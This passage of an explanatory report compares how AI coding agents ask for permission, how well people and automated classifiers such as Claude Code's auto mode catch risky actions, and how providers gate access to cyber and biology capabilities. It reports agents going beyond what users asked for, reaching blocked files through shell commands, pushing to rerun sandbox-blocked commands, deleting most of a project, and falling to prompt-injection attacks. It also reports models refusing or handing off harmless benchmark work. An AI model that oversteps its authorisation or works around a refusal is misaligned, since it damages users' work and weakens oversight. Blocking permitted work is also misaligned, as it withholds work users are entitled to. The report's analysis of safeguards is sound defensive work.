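Most of that gain came from the extra information. A plain log of the same facts in time order reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the better prompt's further reduction to 24.2% could be due to chance. People also took 33 seconds to answer the better prompt, compared with 16 for the ordinary one. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes, so few people would keep reading them carefully. Informative prompts are therefore practical only if an agent seldom needs one.

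The two studies also tested different kinds of danger. The commands in Anthropic's study were dangerous in themselves, whereas most of the overreach in Yan's was dubious only because nobody had asked for it. For example, 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them probably thought it was a good idea. Excluding that call raises their catch rate from 60% to 68%. It is debatable whether a safeguard has failed when the person with authority over the account approves the action, so Yan's figures measure something less clear-cut than Anthropic's do.

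How often danger appears may matter more than any of this. Seven of Yan's 18 actions involved overreach, so participants soon learned to expect it. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Players of a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* also knew to expect threats as they approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. The site recorded about 409,000 decisions. The site's author warns that this was not an academic study and that threats are much rarer in real work.

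| Test of human approval | Dangerous share of requests | Dangerous requests that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers in a coding environment | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev, browser game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt showing consequences | 50% | 76% |

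The tests in the table differ in too many ways to attribute the gap in results to one cause. Still, people did far better when dangerous actions were common and they had reason to look for them. Dangerous actions are rare in real work, as they were in Anthropic's test, so the share that developers normally catch is probably closer to 13.6% than to 60%.

The final difference is who made the final decision. Auto mode blocks an action itself, while Yan's automated reviewer could only allow an action or pass it on to a participant. The reviewer passed on all seven overreach actions, and participants approved them 46% of the time. If it had refused everything it passed on, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions that the tasks needed. Human approval can also let overreach through in auto mode, because users can approve an action it has blocked, and repeated blocks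 bring the prompts back. Anthropic's 89% counts what the classifier blocked, and some of those commands could still run if a user approved them.

### How often automated checks are wrong

Anthropic published auto mode's error rates in March 2026, five months before the test with people. The classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real overreaching actions by agents, which Anthropic employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged later. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees.

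If 10 of the next 10,000 actions are dangerous, auto mode at these rates stops about eight of them and misses about two. It also wrongly blocks about 40 safe actions (0.4% of 9,990). The user or the agent then has to deal with about 48 blocks, of which one in six is justified. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, about one block in 50 is justified. A user who reviews the blocks and finds nearly all of them mistaken could start dismissing them as readily as the old prompts, even though there are far fewer blocks than there were prompts.

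Anthropic backs up its quick filter with a slower model. The filter alone misses 6.6% of overreaching actions and wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary ones, or 849 false blocks in the same 10,000 actions. Adding the slower model prevents about 800 of those false blocks but lets roughly one more overreaching action through.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect. Anthropic adjusted the quick filter using these same 52 cases, so the result may look slightly better than it would on new ones.

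In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. A user might say "clean up the PR", and the classifier would take this as permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It says auto mode is a clear improvement on bypass mode, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

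OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 90.3% of artificial overreach cases and approved 99.1% of real, user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. They also found that testers could sometimes mislead it into approving a command.

### When the request leaves the limits unsaid

Independent researchers have studied consent by giving agents vague instructions. In an early test of this kind, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), auto mode approved most of the actions that went beyond the request, and many actions that changed something never reached the classifier. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites this test.

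Yang and colleagues used the same 128 tasks, such as deleting old test files or cancelling jobs on a shared computer. Each request left it unclear how far the agent could go, and an answer key listed the items it was allowed to touch. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went too far and blocked 19 of 52 that were allowed. The checks in Codex approved 93% of the actions that went too far, and those in Qwen Code, Alibaba's agent, approved 80%. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

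The tasks were deliberately hard. For 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the limit the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so a person with the same information could not have known it either. Yang and colleagues therefore added one sentence to each request stating the limit, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files in one project, and reran the checks on the same recorded actions. Claude Code's classifier now missed 8% instead of 67%, and its false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. The 67% and 42% differ from the original run's figures because the classifier doesn't always give the same answer. Across repeated runs, it missed 10, 13 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

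| Test of an automated check | Dangerous or forbidden actions stopped | Permitted actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 89% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, real overreach (Anthropic) | 83% | 0.4% |
| Auto-review, artificial overreach (Trębacz and colleagues) | 90.3% | 0.9% |
| Auto mode, vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 46% | 37% |
| Auto mode, same tasks with limits stated (Yang and colleagues) | 92% | 2% |

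Stating the limits in an extra sentence helped the agents even more than the checks did. When the agents repeated all the tasks with that sentence, none attempted a forbidden action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%.

A check may not enforce a limit even when the limit is clear. Codex's check rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. Even with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

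The simplest way to learn a limit is to ask the user, but auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. That suits a developer who wants the job done overnight, but it leaves the agent and the classifier to guess what the developer meant. One question at the start, such as "only your own files, or everyone's?", could prevent several dangerous actions later and would probably get a more careful answer than the fiftieth permission prompt. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the limits are unclear, but they did not measure how often this would interrupt people.

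They also took their extra sentences from the answer key, so every limit was complete and correct. Real users would have to write those sentences themselves, and when Yan's participants had the chance to set limits in advance, they mostly put the decision off.

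## Usage data and surveys on agent permission settings

When Yan let people set limits in advance, most of them told the assistant to ask later. Claude Code originally did this by default for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it stopped for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic has since published figures on how users responded. The figures come from real work, where users risk their own files, but Anthropic collected them itself and used them to justify dropping that default.

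### What users did when Claude Code kept asking

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, which Salerno and colleagues cite as an example of approval fatigue. In August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The increase may mean that people were paying less attention, or that newer models proposed fewer actions worth refusing. A high approval rate proves little by itself, as with the change boards at British financial firms.

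The settings people changed are more informative, because they show users removing the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. Fewer than 2% had only narrow rules. The share with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

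Of all users, 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command at least once, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. The 62% includes people who once clicked the button on a harmless command, and the 25% is a share of sessions, so it gives more weight to heavy users. Some bypass sessions run inside sealed containers, the only place where Anthropic recommends the mode, and can do little damage there, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

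### How a strict default can protect less

A strict default protects people better than a mild one if they keep it, but it also leads more of them to opt out. For example, if a strict default stops 95% of the dangerous actions it checks, but 40% of dangerous actions happen where users have opted out, it stops 57% overall. A milder default that stops 80% of the actions it checks, with only 10% happening under opt-outs, stops 72%. In this example, the strict default does better only if less than about 24% of dangerous actions happen under its opt-outs.

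Claude Code's old default also depended on people reading the prompts. If testers' 13.6% catch rate held in ordinary work, and a quarter of dangerous actions came from bypass sessions, the prompts would have stopped about 10% of dangerous actions. If broad rules let through half of the dangerous actions outside bypass sessions without a prompt, that falls to 5%. These figures are rough because nobody has measured how dangerous actions divide between the modes. But the default would have to stop far more than this to match even a mediocre automated check that people leave on.

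Asking often also gives people many chances to opt out. Suppose a developer sees 50 prompts a day and each time has a 1% chance of clicking "don't ask again" or switching the prompts off. About 40% of such developers would do so on the first day, and these opt-outs accumulate, as they did with automatic pension increases.

A developer who read every prompt carefully may have been safer under the strict default than in auto mode, as Anthropic concedes. But a default has to work for people who don't read carefully, since they are the least likely to choose a better setting for themselves.

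### Plans get more scrutiny than single commands

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and writes a plan before it edits anything. The user can accept the plan or return it with comments. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions.

The two figures measure different kinds of objection, because people who reject a plan often want the task done another way, while people who refuse a command usually don't want it run. People who use plan mode have also often chosen to be consulted, so they may be more careful than average. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans, but it does show that they read plans, because they could hardly reject two in five without doing so.

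A plan is easier for users to judge than a command. It usually comes once per task, before the agent has changed anything, and describes the work in ordinary language. The user is the best judge of whether it matches what they want. A command comes in the middle of the work, and the user has to work out its side effects, which is harder.

Developers' accounts fit this explanation. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% because it had chosen a bad approach and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky command. Risky commands may be rarer, but people seem more comfortable judging the agent's purpose than its commands. When asked where agents should pause, 65% chose changes to critical or live systems and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

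This suggests having a person review the plan and leaving most individual commands to an automated check. The developer at the invoicing company might see in the plan that the agent intends to change the rounding function and download a new library, and tell it to do without the library. The agent would then never ask to download it. An approved plan could also state the limits of the task. Stating limits helped both the agents and the checks in Yang and colleagues' tests.

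Reviewing a plan can't replace checking the commands that carry it out. A plan to "remove the old test data" sounds harmless, but the agent may later run the deletion on the wrong database. According to Anthropic, the plan approval screen also offers to continue in auto mode, or in bypass mode if the user started the session with that option. A hurried user could approve a sensible plan and give up every check on how the agent carries it out.

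### The new default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026 (Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). Users previously had to opt in, and Anthropic first offered the mode as a preview for Team customers. Customers using Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft could opt in from early June (Anthropic, 2026, release notes).

The change automatically moved only people who had not chosen a starting mode. They saw a notice, and their new sessions began in auto mode. People who had saved a different choice kept it, though Claude Code might offer once to switch them. If a company's administrator had fixed the setting, nothing changed.

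Claude Code first follows any mode the user names at launch, then any saved setting, and uses the default only if it finds neither. The new default therefore respected people's earlier decisions, but this limited its effect. It mainly moved people from manual approval to auto mode. Sessions in bypass mode, which have the least protection, start that way because someone typed the launch option or saved the setting, so the new default could not move them unless the user agreed. Anthropic's usage figures predate the change, so they don't show how many bypass users accepted the offer to switch.

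Anthropic also made auto mode easier to accept. It stopped charging users on these plans for the extra computing that the checks require. A later version added a button to shell-command prompts that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, so users tired of prompts can avoid them and still have a safeguard.

Administrators can set a default starting mode for a whole organisation, which employees can still change. They can also turn auto mode off so that employees can't select it. Rules that forbid particular commands go further, because they apply in every mode, including bypass.

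Anthropic initially left Enterprise customers out to give administrators time to review the change. By early October, it had extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan and cloud platform, except for organisations under US health-privacy settings. Automated scripts now start in manual mode. Since nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team users, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before making the same change for their organisations.

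Anthropic has both tightened and loosened auto mode since making it the default, according to its changelog. Since 6 November, if a user has turned off usage reporting and Anthropic's servers can't check an action, Claude Code asks the user or refuses. Previously, it used its own classifier. Three days later, Anthropic let add-ons that Claude itself writes switch on without asking in auto mode. In October, it withdrew a message telling Claude that a refusal covers the outcome as well as the exact command, a change directly relevant to the practitioner's fear that an agent was working around refusals. An administrator who approved auto mode in August is therefore now running a somewhat different safeguard without having made another decision.

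### How companies use auto mode

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes three customers. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Vorwerck reports that, across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

Some careful users still require human approval in the few cases where a mistake would be hard to undo or would affect someone else. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking actions by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when the agent reviews a colleague's code. At Garner, a manager stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they are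 probably more satisfied and better organised than most.

Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May contained at least one block, and Vorwerck treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful. False blocks alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, as it did in Anthropic's test, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. To show that the blocks were useful, Gusto would have to review a sample and count how many stopped something harmful.

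### Harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was less common in auto mode (2.4% of sessions) than with manual approval (6.3%), and the gap held at every level of severity. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded them on two scales from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of 7 or more, which covers damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

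Users' choice of mode is another reason to doubt the result, besides uneven flagging. Auto mode was optional at the time, and some people, like the Gusto engineer, go back to manual approval for their riskiest work. If 30% of flagged manual sessions and 12% of flagged auto mode sessions touched live systems, and a fifth of those went badly wrong in either mode, serious harm would appear in 6% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, even though the modes were equally safe. The bias could run the other way if people used auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks.

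If the grader is a model similar to auto mode's classifier, it might make the same mistake and wrongly infer the user's consent, recording the harm as something the user had asked for. That would hide some of auto mode's failures but affect the manual sessions less, because no classifier had made that judgement first. Having people grade a sample of the sessions, without knowing which mode each one used, would show how large the problem is.

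Anthropic also doesn't report the number of sessions, so readers can't tell how much of the gap could be chance, and it gives no figure for bypass mode. Its staggered rollout allows a better test. Users on the Pro, Max and Team plans moved to the new default in August, and Enterprise users moved some weeks later. Anthropic could compare how harm changed in the two groups over those weeks, counting all sessions from users who had never chosen a mode, not only flagged ones. This would resemble the pension studies that compared people hired just before and just after a new default.

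### What developers say about their own habits

Two surveys from autumn 2026 provide evidence from outside the companies. In the first, Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Another said that with a job due in three hours, they would read nothing and test the result afterwards.

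Three quarters of the developers surveyed said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. But 98% were more willing to allow actions that only read something. Reading can still do permanent harm if the agent then sends what it has read, such as a password, to someone else, because the leak can't be undone.

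Developers seem least careful about network access. Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved seven types of action without a close look, and 64% said they often did so for at least one. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or outside services, at 36%. Codex's default of blocking the network therefore protects people from the type of action they are least likely to review closely.

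Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also see more prompts, but the gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. Warning developers about the dangers is therefore unlikely to make permission prompts much more effective.

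Developers who inspected the line-by-line record of an agent's changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. This may only mean that some developers are more careful in general, but it also fits the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which more informative prompts led to safer decisions.

Fewer prompts don't always mean less supervision. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's records of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This works only if the developer notices a mistake before it does damage, which can't happen when an agent runs unattended overnight.

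Both surveys depend on volunteers describing their own behaviour. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 responses, mostly because many people had finished too quickly to have answered carefully. People also tend to overstate how careful they are, so the share who approve without reading is probably higher than either survey reports.

### Public reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports about 13 agents, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 identify a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The user's approval contributed to the problems in 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user faced a prompt that didn't make the command's effects clear, with a few reports involving both.

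The 80 reports with automatic approval make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't show that automatic approval adds little risk, because the reports cover many agents over two years, while Anthropic's figure covers only Claude Code in June 2026 and leaves out people who approved nearly everything through broad rules.

The agents' own limits failed more often than users made mistakes. Weaknesses in the program around the model contributed to 218 reports and mistakes by the model itself to 168, with considerable overlap. These figures may understate user error, because most of the reports are GitHub complaints, where people more readily describe faults in the tool than their own carelessness. Even so, better prompts alone would not have prevented most of the problems.

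One case shows why lasting opt-outs are dangerous. A Cursor user turned off file-deletion protection so the agent could clear up some duplicates, and the setting stayed off. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. An opt-out that expired after the cleanup might have prevented the loss.

### Starting settings in other coding agents

Claude Code is one of several widely used agents, and their defaults differ considerably. The file-damage study compares these defaults. The edit columns cover each agent's own editing tools, and the last column covers the shell commands it runs.

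| Agent | Edits inside the project | Edits outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Allowed | Refused | On |
| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | On |
| GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor | Asks | Refused | Optional |
| Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent | Asks | Refused | Optional |
| OpenCode, an open-source agent | Allowed | Asks | None |
| Claude Code, before auto mode became the default | Asks | Asks | Optional |

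Vendors change these settings often, and the Claude Code row is already out of date because auto mode has replaced most of the prompts. Claude Code's sandbox remains a separate option. Claude Code now relies first on a model's judgement, while Codex relies first on limits that the operating system enforces.

A classifier can misjudge what the user wanted. A sandbox applies the same rules regardless of intent, so it will block a harmless download as well as data theft, and it will let an agent delete everything inside the project folder. Running Claude Code's sandbox alongside auto mode would reduce the damage from the classifier's mistakes, but users have to turn the sandbox on themselves.

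The table can also make an agent look safer than it is. A rule against editing outside files applies only to the agent's built-in tools. If a tool is blocked from opening a file, the agent can often open it with a shell command. This kind of loophole appears in 77 of the 290 reports. A sandbox covers shell commands too, but when a command fails in the sandbox, agents usually offer to rerun it outside. The researchers found that these repeated offers lead some users to switch the sandbox off entirely, just as repeated prompts lead people to use bypass mode.

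Differences between the underlying models can outweigh differences in settings. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. Against Claude models, none succeeded in auto mode and about 0.1% succeeded in bypass mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review and 19% with Full Access. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test, and the attacks cover only one kind of danger. Still, the results are a reason not to rank agents by their starting settings alone.

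In Wu and colleagues' survey, 91% of the developers used at least two agents, so the same person may work under several of these defaults in a day. Someone used to Copilot asking before each edit may expect the same protection in Cursor.

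## Defaults and gates on access to AI models

The invoicing company may also want to build its own product on an AI model, such as a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions. It then inherits another set of defaults, which depend on how it gets the model. It can send each question to the developer through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. It can go through a cloud company that resells the model. Or, if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), it can download them and run the model itself.

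| Route | Who runs the model | Who sets the safeguards | Who can see that someone has loosened them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | The developer | The developer, though customers can adjust some settings | The developer |
| Cloud reseller | The cloud company | The cloud company and the developer, though customers can adjust some settings | The cloud company, and the developer if it receives the data |
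| Downloaded weights | Whoever downloaded them | Whoever downloaded them | Nobody else |

The people who use a company's chatbot don't choose its safeguard settings and usually can't see them. Someone who opts out of a pension plan bears the consequences, but when a company loosens its chatbot's safeguards, much of the harm falls on its customers.

### Content filters

A content filter is a separate program that scores a model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything that scores above a chosen level. Microsoft and Google offer filters for similar material, such as hate speech and sexual content, but with opposite defaults.

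As of May 2026, the older, "classic" version of Microsoft's Foundry service applied filters by default to every model except audio models. For text, the filters blocked hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm of medium severity or worse in both users' messages and the model's answers. They also checked for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. For image generators, they blocked low-severity material too. Filtering was not available for some types of model in Microsoft's wider catalogue.

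Any customer can make Microsoft's content filters stricter or looser, but turning one off requires Microsoft's approval. As of December 2025, only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. Everyone else had to keep the filters on. Customers can still set the threshold to "high" without approval, which lets medium-severity violence and hate through.

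Google, by contrast, has loosened the default safety filter on its Gemini models. In July 2024 the default was "Block some", which blocks content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Google later switched to "Block none" for its newer stable models. By October 2026 the default was "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and all later models, according to Google's *Safety settings*. A developer who had never changed the setting therefore lost the filter by moving to a newer model, possibly without knowing it had existed.

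Google's reason is that its models are now safe enough for most uses without the extra filters. Google also keeps some protections that developers cannot turn off. Its *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms these protections cover.

The argument is reasonable, but a filter can still help when the model is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests by itself and a filter catches 80% of the rest. The filter raises the share of harmful requests stopped only from 95% to 99%, but it cuts the number of harmful answers by four fifths. The gain would be smaller if the filter tended to miss the same requests as the model. Google has to weigh this gain against false blocks, which could affect every developer.

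Developers who need a filter can turn it on with a setting in each request. Few probably will, judging by how few GitHub users turned on two-factor login while it was optional. Google does not report how many developers turn the filters on, or how much harmful content reaches users when the filters are off.

Developers also get little evidence for choosing a filter setting. On Google's cloud service, a filter set to "Off" returns no ratings, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. The invoicing company would not learn how many of its customers' messages a filter would have flagged. A default that only returned ratings would give the company that information without causing false blocks.

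Another weakness is that the Gemini API blocks content according to how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of how severe it is. Google gives the example that "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would find the slashing worse. The standard method on Google's cloud service uses both probability and severity, so the same model with the same threshold can block different things depending on which service provides it.

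OpenAI and Anthropic require developers to get approval before adjusting safeguards against the most dangerous uses, such as cyberattacks. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, two of its generally available models. The checks cover cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced language models, and distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic runs similar checks on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. OpenAI applies its standard cybersecurity safeguards to all customers except those it approves for its Daybreak programme.

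| Safeguard | Starting setting | How a customer loosens it | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, content filters | On | Freely up to a point; approval needed to turn them off | May 2026 (approval rule: December 2025) |
| Google, adjustable filters | Off | No action needed | October 2026 |
| Google, core protections | On | Not possible | October 2026 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity safeguards | On | By applying, then switching the relaxed setting on | Late 2026 |
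| Anthropic, cybersecurity safeguards | On | By applying | October 2026 |

### How verified access works

A filter classifies a request by its text, which in cybersecurity often doesn't reveal whether the request is harmful. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the example of a request for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. Either a thief or a tester hired to simulate a break-in could ask for this. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore use verified access, in which they refuse such requests by default and check the people who want an exception.

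By default, Anthropic's safeguards "block most cyber work" on Claude's generally available models, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Often the user still gets an answer from a weaker model. For example, when the checks flag a risky cybersecurity request to Opus 5.5, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. The biology check works the same way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that it sends flagged requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology.

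The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes seeing a notice in Claude Code that the cyber safeguards had flagged the session and that Opus 4.8 was answering instead. According to the notice, the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. Van de Meer applied for verified access and completed the process that day.

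Anthropic offers three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out as of October 2026:

| Level | Who can apply | Main checks | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of the work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team, for simulated attacks | Organisations | Also proof of the team's experience or accreditation | 75 | Two weeks, but reviews are running late |
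| Specialized, for tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | Also proof of authority to test such systems; joint review with the US government | 25 | None |

An applicant who asks for a high level of access but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues, which makes the delay less of a burden. Anthropic also lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

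OpenAI's Daybreak has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red, for approved organisations, adds models that OpenAI trained for security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest of these models in November 2026, and organisations with Red access need further approval to use it. OpenAI has also tightened the rules for its stronger general models. Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red relaxes them on GPT-6.2 Astra.

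Approval usually takes effect only after someone turns the access on. At OpenAI, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for chosen users or projects. In the Codex app, the user must then turn on a switch that is off by default in each new installation. Anthropic's Enterprise customers likewise have to assign the access to particular roles. On its smaller Team plans, however, approval applies at once to every user. If the invoicing company had a Team plan and one security engineer, the sales staff would get the relaxed safeguards too.

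Providers also try to stop approved customers from passing their exceptions on to others. OpenAI bars customers from using ordinary Daybreak access in products for outsiders, though Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI has let companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into security products. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service a customer offers, and it doesn't yet accept products whose users can write their own requests to the model.

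After approval, the provider watches for misuse. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data unless their organisation has an exemption. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet allow people to review the warnings from automated checks, so most Bedrock customers can't join the programme. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system Anthropic introduced in September 2026 that monitors automatically for misuse without keeping customers' data. By October it was not yet generally available.

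Some conditions of access are easier to verify than others. Anthropic's system keeps relaxed access inactive in any workspace whose login keys break the rules. If an organisation exceeds its user limit at the higher levels, all its workspaces lose relaxed access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic also requires background checks on Red Team users, but the organisation only attests that it carries them out. This condition depends on self-reporting, as Ontario's surgical checklists did.

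OpenAI combines its access gate with safer defaults for approved users. It uses app settings to move Daybreak customers from Codex's Full Access to Auto-review, which makes sense because a model that refuses less can do more damage without a sandbox. Since September 2026, it has also required individuals with Daybreak access to log in with a hardware security key.

### What the published numbers measure

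OpenAI tested how often its models carry out advanced cybersecurity requests, such as turning several flaws into one working attack.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the separate filter around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of requests the model completed barely rose, so nearly all refusals of these requests come from the model's training. This gives some support to Google's view that a well-trained model needs less filtering, although the filter may matter more for ordinary defensive work, which the model is willing to do.

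OpenAI's test includes no malicious users, so the 1.5% does not measure how well the standard model catches them. Its refusals, 98.5% of the total, would all be wrong if every request came from an authorised tester, and all be right if every request came from a criminal. The figures show only how much the gate controls, so the result depends heavily on whom OpenAI lets through.

Outside tests give a better idea of how many harmless requests the default refuses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from two testing companies. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in the company's index to an older model, and most of these were science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Benchmark questions are mostly harmless, so most of these were probably false blocks. Anthropic accepts false blocks in biology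 because it thinks misuse there could be catastrophic. It has kept revising the safeguards since Fable 5's launch, so the rates may now be lower.

Verified access can also help defenders find security flaws. Claude Mythos is Anthropic's most capable family of models for cybersecurity. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the count comes from a survey of only some partners. These figures show the value of giving skilled defenders a strong model, but they don't measure how well the gate kept attackers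 out.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's guide to its programme gives the number of applicants, the share rejected or the number of approved users later removed for misuse. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but this is a target, not a count of approved users. The number of removals would be the most useful of the missing figures because it would set a minimum for how many misusers the review failed to screen out.

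Anthropic's review of its partners could not stop people who never applied for access to its Mythos model. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays an account that a few members of a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group had reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. OpenAI doesn't expect its own checks to prevent all misuse, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, its application form in Japanese.

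Access to Mythos has also become much wider. In April, Anthropic chose the organisations that could use it. Since October, individuals have been able to apply for Defense access, which includes Mythos with safeguards suited to that level. Applicants must prove their identity and describe their security work. Anthropic can't examine each person in a two-day review as closely as it could examine 50 partners, so more of the protection now depends on the remaining filters and monitoring.

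### Downloaded models and the software that runs them

A provider's filters run on its own servers, so they don't protect anyone who runs downloaded weights. Refusals learned in training are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals with further training, and the provider can't see or reverse this. The defaults that still matter are in the software people use to open and run the model.

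One default determines whether opening a model file can run code. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, traditionally saved them in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when the file is loaded, so a model file from a stranger could install malware. PyTorch's developers added a restricted loading mode that accepts only the model's numbers and a short list of harmless data types. Programmers initially had to turn it on, but it became the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025.
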